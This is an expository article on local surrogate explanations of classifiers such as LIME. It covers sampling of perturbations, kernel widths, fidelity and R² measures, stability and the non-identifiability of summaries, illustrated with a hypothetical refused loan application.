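# Human-readable summaries of a classifier's behaviour around a data point

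## What a local summary of a classifier is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, photographs by the kind of object they show, or loan applications by whether the applicant is likely to repay. Most classifiers learn to do this from examples, and the resulting function can have millions of parameters, too many for anyone to read. A local summary is a short, readable description of what the classifier does on inputs close to one chosen input. It can be a weighted list of words, a rule, a contrasting case or a paragraph of prose. Papers in explainable AI, the field that studies these summaries, mostly call them "local explanations".

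Here, f is the classifier and x is the input being explained. The output f(x) is either a class or the probability of a class. The probability carries more information. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) notes that 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label under a threshold of 0.5. With more than two classes, summaries usually cover one class at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) does this in LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that much of the later work builds on.

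### Why the description can be short

Suppose a classifier has to tell points inside a right-angled triangle from points outside it, given a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Over the whole plane, both coordinates matter equally. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used a case like this in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* to show that each coordinate's influence varies from point to point. Near the hypotenuse and the corners, both coordinates affect the class, but along either of the other two edges the class depends almost entirely on one of them. "Only the horizontal coordinate matters" is therefore a good account of the classifier for a point beside the vertical edge, but it is false for the plane as a whole.

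Rao (2025) formalises the general point in *The Limits of AI Explainability* by measuring the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Any simplification of f, meaning a function with a shorter program, must differ from f on some input, because a function that agreed with f everywhere would be f. Rao also proves that, for a given length of description, the smallest achievable worst-case error near x is never larger than the smallest achievable over all inputs, because a description that is accurate everywhere is also accurate near x.

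That inequality shows only that keeping a summary local makes it no worse. How much better it gets depends on the classifier. If the probability f gives can change by at most L per unit of distance, then the single number f(x) is within L times r of the classifier's output for every input within distance r of x. With L at 0.5 and r at 0.1, the error is at most 0.05. There is no such small bound for a classifier whose output swings back and forth within that distance, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a faithful linear summary may then not exist.

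In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) define a local explanation of a classifier f at a point x as a region around x paired with a simple classifier that approximates f on that region. Shrinking the region always helps accuracy, but it can leave the explanation uninformative. If the region contains only x, a constant achieves zero error and conveys nothing beyond f(x). If the region covers every possible input, the simple classifier has to replace f altogether, and there would be no reason to keep f. Useful summaries lie between these extremes, and a summary is hard to check if its region isn't stated.

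Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a simple stand-in for a black-box model must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because the model would not be a black box if the stand-in were completely faithful. This argument restates Rao's result when the stand-in covers the whole classifier. It is weaker against a local stand-in, since anyone who can query f can measure the agreement on a stated region and make no claim about the rest of the input space.

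### From a refused loan to a readable summary

A hypothetical loan applicant earns 31,000 a year, asks to borrow 15,000 and has held the same job for nine years. The bank's classifier estimates the probability of default at 0.62, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5.

To summarise the classifier around this application, an analyst samples the neighbourhood by making altered copies of the application, called perturbations. One copy might change the person's income to 38,000, another the request to 9,000, another the time in the job to two years, and others several of these at once. The analyst runs each copy through the classifier and records the resulting probability, without needing to see inside the classifier. The analyst then describes each copy more plainly with a few yes-or-no statements, such as "income under 35,000" and "request over 12,000", and trains a simple model g, the local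 surrogate, to predict the recorded probabilities from those statements alone. If g is a weighted sum, its weights are the summary. The applicant might read that an income under 35,000 added 0.14 to the probability of default, that a request over 12,000 added 0.11, and that long service subtracted 0.05.

Nearly every method follows these steps, though their order can change. With text, it is easier to alter the readable form and then translate the altered versions back into the classifier's input format. The introductory blog post *LIME* (April 2016) takes the sentence "I hate this movie", deletes words to get "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate", and queries the classifier on each. The classifier may depend on many words across all the sentences it could receive, but "hate" is probably the only word that matters around this one.

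### The classifier's features, the summary's features and the summary

The classifier's features are the numbers f takes in or computes with. For the loan, these might be standardised values and numerical codes. For text, they are often word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words. The summary features are the terms the summary uses to describe an input, such as words, patches of an image or income bands. An input's interpretable representation is its encoding in those terms. The summary is one statement, made in those terms, about f's behaviour near x.

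Readers who confuse these make predictable mistakes. The analyst chose the figure of 35,000 when dividing incomes into bands, and the classifier may have no threshold near it, but our applicant might conclude that the bank has a cut-off there and that an income of 35,001 would help a good deal. A vocabulary can also be unable to express what the classifier responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present or absent image patches cannot express that, however well the analyst fits it.

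The vocabulary can also confuse readers when the classifier is simple. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) worked with social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The model was a linear regression with over 400 features, all chosen by people and worded in ordinary language. Most of the confusion and distrust still came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Zytek and colleagues conclude that the form of the data that suits a model differs from the form that suits a decision-maker, and that someone has to build a way to convert the first into the second.

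### The general objective

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote down what a local surrogate should achieve as a single minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the summary for the input x, and G is the family of candidate summaries, for example all weighted sums or all decision trees over the chosen summary features. The proximity measure π_x defines the neighbourhood. Its value π_x(z) is large when the input z resembles x and small when it does not. L measures how badly g imitates f, with mistakes close to x counting for more. In LIME, L is the squared difference between the two outputs, weighted by proximity and summed over the perturbations.

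Ω(g) measures complexity, so a larger value is worse. For a tree it might be the depth, and for a weighted sum the number of nonzero weights. Lowering one of the two terms usually raises the other, since a longer list can follow f more closely. LIME's version for text avoids having to choose how much each term counts by setting Ω to zero for a list of up to K words and to infinity for a longer one. The fitting procedure then searches for the best list within that limit.

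A summary with low complexity can still be hard to understand. For example, a list of three embedding coordinates has a very low Ω, but people can't interpret it. Readability depends mostly on the choice of G and the summary features, which happens before any minimising begins.

The classifier f takes the original input while g takes its re-description, so the two functions have different domains. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, point out that when the classifier's inputs are continuous and the surrogate's are yes-or-no, this is not function approximation in the strict sense. In their own stricter framework, f and g have the same inputs. If f is already simple enough to belong to G and the perturbations span all of its inputs, the fitting must return f itself, which LIME does not require.

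Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. The distance between f and the family G is the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any member of G achieves. However well a summary fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst error is at least this distance. The best summary of a classifier at x is therefore undefined until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

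### Gradients before LIME

Researchers were describing classifiers near a single point before this formula existed. Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the class probability at x, which is a list with one number per feature. Each number gives the direction and rate at which the probability changes as that feature increases slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) did much the same for photographs. It approximated the class score near one image with a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) and ranked pixels by the size of their coefficients.

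Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the shared intuition but found two faults with gradients. Where a classifier is very confident, its probability curve is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero and hard to interpret. A gradient also has as many entries as the input has features, with nothing like Ω to keep it short. The two methods are more closely related than they seemed in 2016, though. Han and colleagues showed that a linear surrogate converges to the plain gradient when the fitting compares slopes instead of outputs and the neighbourhood shrinks towards a point.

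### Three parts of a surrogate explainer

The objective leaves almost every choice unspecified, and LIME is one way of making those choices. In *bLIMEy* ("build LIME yourself"), Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019) complained that people mistake LIME for the whole family of surrogate methods, and they divided these methods into modules. Their scheme extends an earlier one by Henin and Le Métayer, which had only sampling and explanation generation modules.

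| Module | What it does | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable representation | Translates inputs into summary features and, where necessary, back | Income bands, yes-or-no statements |
| Data sampling | Produces inputs near x and collects the classifier's outputs on them | Altered copies of the application |
| Explanation generation | Fits a simple model to those outputs and reads the summary off it | A weighted sum with three terms |

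This division lets a user change one part and keep the others. On a toy problem with a curved decision boundary, Sokol and colleagues replaced the linear model with a small decision tree. The tree followed the boundary better and produced conditions joined by "and" and "or" instead of weights. Text and images need a readable representation before sampling can start, because random changes to single characters or pixels would be meaningless. This representation is optional for tables of numbers.

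The parts are separable, but they affect one another. If the sampler produces copies only on x's side of the decision boundary, the classifier may give them all the same class and nearly the same probability, which leaves nothing for any simple model to fit. A poor summary is therefore not enough to identify which part is at fault.

Some well-known methods are hard to fit into any such scheme. The main example is Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a prediction among the features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude Shapley values from their definition because it is unclear which region and which local classifier they correspond to. Han and colleagues include one version, KernelSHAP, as a linear fit. They disagree mostly about what counts as a neighbourhood. For Han and colleagues, it can be a distribution over ways of switching features on and off, which need not define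 a region around x.

### Local and global

A global summary describes f over all its inputs, and a local one describes it around x. Neither can be inferred from the other. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature can matter a lot overall and not at all near x, or the reverse. They propose conveying the global behaviour by showing users a small set of local summaries that together cover the important features. This set gives a sense of how the classifier behaves, but it doesn't describe the behaviour on inputs between the chosen examples.

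Whether a local summary is easier to compute than a global one depends on the type of model, as Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. They study sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that, when held at their values in x, determine the class whatever values the other features take. A global sufficient reason does this for every x. In linear models, choosing a local set is computationally easy and choosing a global one is hard. In decision trees, finding the smallest global set takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest local set is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. In neural networks, too, the local problem is harder than the global one.

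This does not contradict Rao, whose result concerns how accurate a short description can be, not how long it takes to find. "Local" also means something different here. A sufficient reason is local in that it concerns one decision, but its guarantee covers inputs that may differ from x in every feature the reason leaves out, however far from x they are.

### The model and the world

A summary of a classifier is a claim about the classifier. Afroogh and colleagues observe that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and the word's ordinary meaning makes the two easy to confuse. Burger concludes that because a surrogate can faithfully reproduce the classifier's errors, the surrogate's agreement with the classifier needs to be checked separately from the classifier's accuracy.

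For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME's summary of one prediction included "Posting", a word from the message header, among the words that counted. In the training data, 99% of the messages with that word belonged to the atheism group. The summary was informative about the classifier, though it would be absurd as a description of how atheists write.

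The right method can depend on whether a person wants to learn about the model or about the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of computing Shapley values. The interventional version breaks the statistical links between features, while the observational version keeps them, so a feature can get credit because it is correlated with others. In a mortality model that had no access to body mass index, the observational version still gave body mass index some of the credit.

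That behaviour is wrong for a refused applicant. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on a large set of peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by the interventional and observational versions, and set the top-ranked features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell far more with the interventional ranking, because changing a feature that the model ignores does not change its prediction. The observational ranking did better in a search for genes behind a drug response. They simulated a response driven by 40 genes out of 1,000, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 because the fitted model had used some genes from correlated groups and left out others.

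Even a summary that describes the model accurately does not identify causal effects. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that assign a number to each feature, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that most of these numbers describe associations relative to some reference, and can be read as causal effects only under assumptions that are rarely stated. If our applicant takes a better-paid job, income rises but years of service fall from nine to zero. The application then differs in two places, so the weight on income alone is not enough to predict whether the bank will lend.

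## Choosing the nearby inputs and measuring agreement on them

A local surrogate can only imitate what the classifier did on the analyst's copies of the input. If no copy of the loan application combines a higher income with zero years of service, the surrogate is fitted without data on applicants who have just changed jobs, and it would agree with the classifier about them only by chance. The analyst has to decide which copies to draw, how much each one counts, and, after the fitting, which inputs to use for comparing the surrogate with the classifier.

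### Drawing the copies

For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues start from the words or image patches in x. They choose how many to keep, with every number equally likely, then choose which ones at random and delete the other words or grey out the other patches. The resulting copies are only loosely "nearby", since a copy of a twenty-word review loses about half its words on average, and copies missing one word are as common as copies with only one word left.

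When x is a row in a table, the LIME software library makes 5,000 altered copies of it by default, according to its documentation. It draws each numerical value from a normal distribution with that column's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and each categorical value according to how often the categories occur there. The copies therefore centre on the average training record and not on x, unless the user switches on an option to sample around x. If the bank's applicants earn 52,000 on average, most of the altered incomes for our applicant, who earns 31,000, will lie around 52,000. Every applicant's copies come from the same distribution, and only the weighting afterwards makes the fit local.

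In his textbook chapter *LIME*, Christoph Molnar calls this practice problematic but notes that copies spread over the whole dataset are more likely to include some with a different prediction, so the surrogate has something to learn from. Research papers don't always describe the default correctly. In *Improving the Quality of Explanations with Local Embedding Perturbations*, Jia, Bailey and colleagues (2019) describe LIME's sampler as adding Gaussian noise to x, so their comparisons with "LIME" concern the optional setting.

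### The proximity kernel and its width

LIME weights each copy z with an exponential kernel:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance, such as cosine distance for text or straight-line distance for tabular data, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 for a copy identical to x, 0.37 for a copy at distance σ, and 0.02 for a copy at distance 2σ.

Suppose the bank's average applicant earns 52,000, asks for 10,000 and has been in the same job for five years, with standard deviations of 20,000, 5,000 and four years. Raising our applicant's income to 38,000 produces a copy 0.35 standard deviations away. The table gives the weights of three copies under three widths when the user has turned off the library's default sorting of numbers into quartiles.

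| Altered copy | Distance from x | Weight at σ = 0.3 | Weight at σ = 1.3 | Weight at σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 38,000 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Income 38,000, request 9,000 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| The bank's average applicant | 1.76 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.97 |

The library's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which is 1.3 for three columns. At a width of 10, the kernel has almost no effect, and the surrogate describes the bank's applicants in general. At a width of 0.3, only copies very close to x have much weight. Widths are not always comparable between papers because *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME, divides the squared distance by twice the squared width. A copy one width away then has weight 0.61 instead of 0.37.

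The default also becomes less local as columns are added, because distances grow too. With 100 independent columns and an applicant about as unusual as the average record, the squared distance to a copy averages about 200, σ² is 56, and a typical copy has a weight of about 0.03. Small weights do little harm by themselves, since the fit depends mostly on their ratios. But the distances are so similar that a copy whose squared distance is one standard deviation below average counts only about 1.5 times as much as a typical one, so the kernel hardly selects a neighbourhood.

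Narrowing the kernel causes a different problem. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest's predictions about wines, and at a width of 0.1 LIME returned a weight of zero for every feature. LIME draws its copies without regard to σ and applies the kernel afterwards. As σ shrinks, nearly all the weight ends up on x itself, and a constant fits a single point perfectly. (Going from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features.)

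To fix this, they draw the copies at distances comparable to σ and weight them all equally. An image patch can then be partly faded to black rather than only present or absent. For a smooth classifier, the surrogate's weights approach the gradient as σ goes to zero. But a random forest's output is flat between jumps, so a very narrow neighbourhood still gives weights of zero. The method also can't handle text, because a word can't be partly present. Gaudel and colleagues also found that the best width depends on the input. For three inputs to the same neural network, the fit was best at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

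*OptiLIME* (2020) chooses the kernel width automatically. The user sets a minimum quality of fit, and the algorithm searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. In its experiments, widening the kernel made the fit worse on average but the weights steadier from run to run, so the widest acceptable kernel also gives the steadiest weights. The search has to run LIME many times, which *Green LIME* (2025) criticises as inefficient, and the user still has to decide what fit is acceptable. *Regional Explanations* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the right width is undefined in practice, because nobody knows the true local importance of the features. An analyst can measure how good the fit is on a neighbourhood, but a good fit doesn't show that the neighbourhood matters.

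### Sampling around the nearest boundary

A refused applicant mostly wants to know what keeps the probability above 0.5. The answer depends on the classifier's behaviour at the decision boundary, but a sampler centred on the average record may put few copies near the part of the boundary closest to x. Laugel, Renard and colleagues made this criticism in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018).

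The right-angled triangle from the previous section shows how this happens. Near a point x just outside the vertical edge, only the horizontal coordinate decides the class. But copies scattered over the whole triangle also fall on both sides of the hypotenuse and the bottom edge, and a linear surrogate has to fit all three edges with one straight line. It therefore gives weight to the vertical coordinate, which is irrelevant near x. As Jia and colleagues put it, features with global influence can hide those with local influence. A narrower kernel doesn't necessarily help, because if x is some way from the boundary, the copies that still have much weight may all have the same class.

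Laugel and colleagues therefore search for the nearest place where the predicted class changes, and draw the copies around that place instead of around x. The resulting summary describes what separates x from the other class, while LIME's describes how the output varies around x. The two are nearly the same for an applicant at 0.52, but the boundary nearest to an applicant at 0.97 may be far away, and a summary of the classifier there describes its behaviour on people quite unlike the applicant.

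Jia and colleagues tested a variant that they credit to the same paper. It draws copies uniformly from a ball around x extending to the nearest training record of the other class. To check how local a surrogate is, they measured its accuracy on test points drawn around x at increasing spreads. A local surrogate should be most accurate close to x and less accurate further out. The ball variant behaved this way on two-dimensional data with a wavy boundary, but a surrogate fitted to ordinary Gaussian noise was about equally accurate at every radius, so it had learned the general trend. Laugel and colleagues had found the same.

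*ABLE* (2025) builds its local models from adversarial pairs, which are very similar inputs on opposite sides of the classifier's decision boundary. Other methods search for the boundary in a learned space.

### Neighbourhoods that follow the data

Filling each column separately ignores the links between columns, so a copy might describe a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The classifier will return a probability for this person, but it may never have trained on anyone similar, and the surrogate is then fitted to that probability along with the others.

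Burger measured how common such copies are, and found that giving the noise the same correlations as the data makes them much rarer when features are tightly linked, but makes little difference otherwise. Burger first simulated two features with a correlation of 0.95, and counted the copies that fell in regions as sparse as those containing the rarest tenth of the data. With noise of half a standard deviation, 38% of copies did so when each feature got independent noise, and 1.2% when the noise was correlated. In measurements of breast tumours, the figures were 66% and 12% for radius and perimeter, which are almost perfectly correlated. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of 0.31, both figures were about 7%.

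Adding noise does not enforce hard limits, even when the noise is correlated. Burger took 250 people from the Adult dataset of US census records and made 5,000 copies of each, using five numerical columns: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. Of these copies, 72.9% were physically impossible with independent noise and 73.2% with correlated noise. Most of the impossible copies had negative capital gains or losses, which the dataset records as amounts of zero or more. If a person has zeros in both columns, Gaussian noise pushes each value below zero half the time, so both stay valid in only a quarter of copies. Drawing whole records from the 150 most similar people in the training data produced no violations.

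The 73% applies to Gaussian noise on columns where most values are zero, and isn't a general failure rate for LIME. When LIME's own sampler was run on six columns that excluded capital gains and losses, only 0.2% of the copies broke a physical limit. Almost all the copies contained fractions where the census has whole numbers, but a classifier may not be sensitive to that.

Jia and colleagues keep the copies realistic by estimating the shape of the data around x. They use local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how fast the number of records grows with distance from a point. If the records near x lie along a curve, doubling the radius roughly doubles the number inside it. If they lie on a sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number. The dimensionality is the exponent, here 1 or 2, however many columns the table has. With F(r) as the probability that a record lies within distance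 r, it is the limit of r F′(r) / F(r) as r shrinks to zero. Jia and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k between a point and its k nearest training records:

LID = −[ (1 / (k − 1)) Σ log(r_j / r_k) ]⁻¹, summing over j from 1 to k − 1

Three neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give 0.96, which is close to a line.

Their sampler, LEAP (local embedding aided perturbation), collects the nearest training records and uses principal component analysis to fit a flat surface through them, with as many dimensions as the estimate at x. It projects x onto this surface, draws copies there and converts them back to the original columns. On the wavy two-dimensional data, the estimated dimensionality averaged 1.37 around the explained inputs, 1.4 around LEAP's copies and 18.4 around copies made with Gaussian noise. The estimate can far exceed the data's two dimensions because the nearest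 records to a copy far from all the data are all at nearly the same distance from it, which makes the logarithms in the formula close to zero and the estimate very large. A high estimate is therefore useful for detecting copies that have moved away from the data.

LEAP also came closer to known right answers than Gaussian noise in most of Jia and colleagues' comparisons. In a more practical test, they trained a random forest to detect spam among YouTube comments. They took the word that, according to the summary, counted most towards the opposite class, increased its occurrence tenfold and checked whether the class changed. It did for 95.4% of the summaries made with LEAP and 87.3% of those made with Gaussian noise. For one spam comment, the word was "The" with Gaussian noise, and repeating it had no effect. With LEAP, it was "projects", and repeating it changed the class to "not spam". The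 test is a little odd, though, because a comment that repeats "projects" ten times is well outside any realistic neighbourhood.

Realistic copies suit a summary of how the classifier treats plausible applicants, but an analyst who wants to know how it handles corrupted or unusual records has to include some of those. Burger recommends stating which of these cases the summary covers.

### Fitting inputs and evaluation inputs

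Fidelity is agreement between the surrogate g and the classifier f, and it has no value until someone specifies the inputs. Burger calls the distribution that supplies the copies for fitting the fitting distribution, and the one on which the analyst checks agreement the evaluation distribution, μ. They need not be the same. The disagreement is the expected squared difference:

Δ_μ(g, f) = E[(g(z) − f(z))²], with z drawn from μ

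A smaller squared difference means closer agreement. When both outputs are probabilities, the squared difference can be interpreted using the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. If events occurred with the probabilities f gives, using g instead of f as the forecast would raise the expected Brier score at z by (g(z) − f(z))².

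A disagreement of 0.001 is hard to judge without knowing how much the classifier's output varies. R² compares the surrogate's errors with those of the best constant. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give a version with kernel weights:

R² = 1 − Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

Here fᵢ and gᵢ are the two outputs on copy i, wᵢ is the copy's weight and f̄ is the weighted mean of the classifier's outputs. Suppose the classifier returns 0.62, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.35 on four equally weighted copies, and the surrogate returns 0.60, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.39. The squared errors add up to 0.0040 and the squared deviations from the mean to 0.0398, so R² is 0.90. An R² of zero means the surrogate is no better than a constant, and a negative value means it is worse. A low R² can accompany an accurate summary if the classifier is almost flat near x, because there is hardly any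 variation to explain and "nothing here matters much" would be correct.

Burger's Target-Model Skill (TMS) allows any reference predictor r in place of the best constant:

TMS_μ(g; r) = 1 − Δ_μ(g, f) / Δ_μ(r, f)

It equals R² when r is the mean of f over the evaluation inputs.

The LIME library returns an R² for the same weighted copies it used for fitting. *Green LIME* proposes a normalised squared error and advises using the same kernel and width as the explanation method. Scores like these show whether the fitting worked, but not how well the surrogate agrees with the classifier on other inputs, including inputs much closer to x than most of the copies were.

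Burger's first experiment shows how large the difference can be. The data were 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, a standard toy problem, and the classifier was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Burger picked 50 locations where the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each, Burger drew 3,000 copies from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, fitted a logistic regression to them, and evaluated it on 4,500 new copies from the same distribution. The reference for the skill score was a constant, the classifier's average output over the fitting copies.

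| Distance from the explained input | Share of copies | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Disagreement near the explained inputs was about double the overall figure. At the explained inputs themselves, where the classifier's probability was about 0.5, the surrogates were off by 0.19 on average. Burger had fitted these surrogates to class labels, which carry less information than probabilities. That lost information did not cause the errors, because a second set fitted to the classifier's probabilities had almost the same errors.

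The average hides this because few of the copies are close to x. Under a two-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of landing within distance r of the centre is 1 − exp(−r²/2). For r = 0.3 this is 1 − exp(−0.045), or 4.4%, which matches the 4.3% in the experiment. If the error within that radius doubled to 0.219, the overall disagreement would rise only from 0.054 to 0.058. The problem is much worse with more features. With ten, the probability of landing within 0.3 is about 1.5 in a billion, so an evaluation set of 4,500 copies would almost certainly contain none that close.

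Some of the effect comes from the experiment's design. The two crescents are only about three units across, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 covers much of the dataset, and Burger applied no proximity kernel. All 50 explained inputs were also on the decision boundary, where the classifier's output changes fastest. The experiment shows that skill can be 0.742 over a neighbourhood and 0.258 near its centre, but not that surrogates usually fail near x. The 0.258 would be the same or lower if it were measured against the best constant for the inner circle alone.

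### Why a good fit does not single out one summary

A surrogate that agrees with the classifier everywhere in the neighbourhood can still give a misleading list of reasons, because surrogates with different weights can make the same predictions. Burger's last experiment came close to this. The classifier was a random forest using six columns of the Adult data: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 people, Burger built a neighbourhood of 1,500 records by resampling the 150 most similar people in the training data. Burger then shuffled some or all of the columns in the neighbourhood, which keeps the values in each column but breaks the links between columns. Each time, Burger fitted a surrogate's weights with LIME's procedure and evaluated the surrogate on the same 50 real records near the person.

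| How the neighbourhood was made | Average change in weights | Top feature changed | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records, drawn a second time | 0.019 | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.052 | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.048 | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 0.060 | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.247 | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

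The changes are relative to a first draw of whole records, which had a disagreement of 0.0064. Drawing again changed the top feature for 8% of people through random variation alone. Shuffling changed it for at least twice as many people but left the disagreement almost unchanged, so nobody could have used fidelity to choose between these summaries. LIME's own sampler changed the weights far more and fitted worse, but it differs from the others in several ways, and Burger does not attribute the result to any one of them.

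*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why this can happen. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparently meaningful brain activity. The paper treats an explanation as something a researcher infers from a model's responses, as a statistician infers a parameter from data. An interpretability task consists of a distribution of questions about the model, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest expected error. For a local surrogate, the questions are the inputs drawn from μ, the allowed explanations are the family G, and the error is the squared difference.

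Suppose that in every copy of the loan application, "income under 35,000" (A) and "request over 12,000" (B) are either both true or both false. The classifier returns a default probability of 0.5 when they are true and 0.3 when they are false. Three possible surrogates fit perfectly, each with an R² of 1: 0.3 + 0.2A, 0.3 + 0.2B, and 0.3 + 0.5A − 0.3B. The third implies that asking for more money makes default less likely. Limiting each summary to one feature excludes the third surrogate but gives no way to choose between the other two.

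The paper's example is a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher only observes inputs and outputs, "the first node does it", "the second node does it" and "both do" all predict perfectly. The first two are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't decide between them. The researcher can find the right explanation by forcing each node to 1 in turn while the input is 0. The output becomes 1 both times, which only the explanation with both nodes predicts. In the loan case, the researcher would need copies in which one of A and B occurs without the other. A sampler that follows the data avoids those copies if the two always occur together in real applications, so realistic sampling can make a summary more ambiguous.

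A narrower neighbourhood makes a good fit easier to achieve, so the fit is weaker evidence for the explanation's particular weights. When at least one allowed explanation fits perfectly and some inputs are then removed, every explanation that fit perfectly still does, and others may too.

LIME's output is not arbitrary once all the settings are fixed. If the features vary separately across the copies, an ordinary weighted sum has one best set of weights, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that LIME's weights for any classifier approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. But other weights can fit almost as well, and a different sampler leads to different values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that the evidence does not distinguish between, instead of only the one the method returned.

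### Stability across repeated runs

LIME makes its copies of an input at random, so two runs on the same input give somewhat different weights. The usual test is to repeat the run with new random seeds and measure how much the weights vary. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a paper on energy systems, runs LIME ten times per input and computes the variance of the weights. The weights were very consistent for fault detection, but for a neural network that predicts energy use, they varied more near the boundaries between building types.

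High stability doesn't show that the surrogate has found a good local approximation, though the paper takes it as a sign of one. The all-zero summaries that Gaudel and colleagues got from a very narrow kernel would be perfectly stable. The convergence proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* also holds for classifiers that no weighted sum can fit, so an analyst can get stable weights for those just by drawing more copies. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, repeated runs measure estimation error, but they don't show whether the family of surrogates is too simple for the classifier or whether several explanations fit equally well.

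"Stability" also has other meanings. *ABLE* also uses it for the effect of adding a little noise to x. Molnar's chapter describes a simulation in which two very close points got very different explanations, and counts this against LIME. That criticism is sometimes fair, but if the classifier's output bends sharply between the two points, faithful summaries should differ. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the word for how evenly a method performs across explained inputs, measured by the standard deviation of the surrogate's error. At the default kernel width, LIME had larger and more variable errors than the paper's own method, HF-LIME, on diabetes and wine datasets.

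Even a stable summary with high measured fidelity can be deceptive, because a developer can design a model so that explainers that rely on perturbations produce misleading summaries of it.

Yao and colleagues ask researchers to report how they defined the neighbourhood, the sampling and kernel settings, the local R², and how much the summary changes with new seeds and small changes to x. Burger would add the error close to x and the share of impossible copies, but advises against combining these into one reliability score because how much each matters depends on what the summary is for.

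## Hand-designed summary features: words, image segments and value ranges

To write a summary in words, image segments or income bands, an analyst has to divide the explained input into those parts and make copies that lack some of them. The analyst usually encodes each copy as a row of ones and zeros, one per part. A 1 means the part is the same as in the explained input and a 0 means it is absent, so the explained input is a row of ones. The classifier can't take these rows as input, so the analyst has to turn each one back into a text, an image or a record. Many of the problems with hand-designed features come from deciding what to put in place of an absent part.

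### Words

Text is the easiest case. Software splits the text at the spaces and gives each distinct word a position. For "I hate this movie", the row 1101 stands for "I hate movie". The software only needs to store the original word order to turn any row back into text, and the same row always gives the same text. In LIME's encoding, a word that occurs three times has one position, so setting that position to 0 removes all three occurrences.

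Text can be split into words at spaces, but Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, also suggest word stems and groups of words. In "not a good film", deleting "not" reverses the meaning. If the analyst treats "not a good" as a single part, the summary has one weight for the whole phrase, so it no longer separates the effects of "good" and the negation.

Sokol and Flach consider text the only common kind of data from which parts can truly be removed, because text classifiers accept inputs of varying length. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, say that words usually can't be removed, and replace each missing word with the placeholder UNKWORDS. Both deletion and replacement can produce odd sentences, such as "I this movie" and "I UNKWORDS this movie", and a classifier may respond to the oddness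 as well as to the missing word.

### What covers an image segment

A single pixel rarely affects a prediction, so software groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into segments, also called superpixels. LIME's default algorithm for this is quickshift. Another common one, SLIC, clusters pixels by colour and position.

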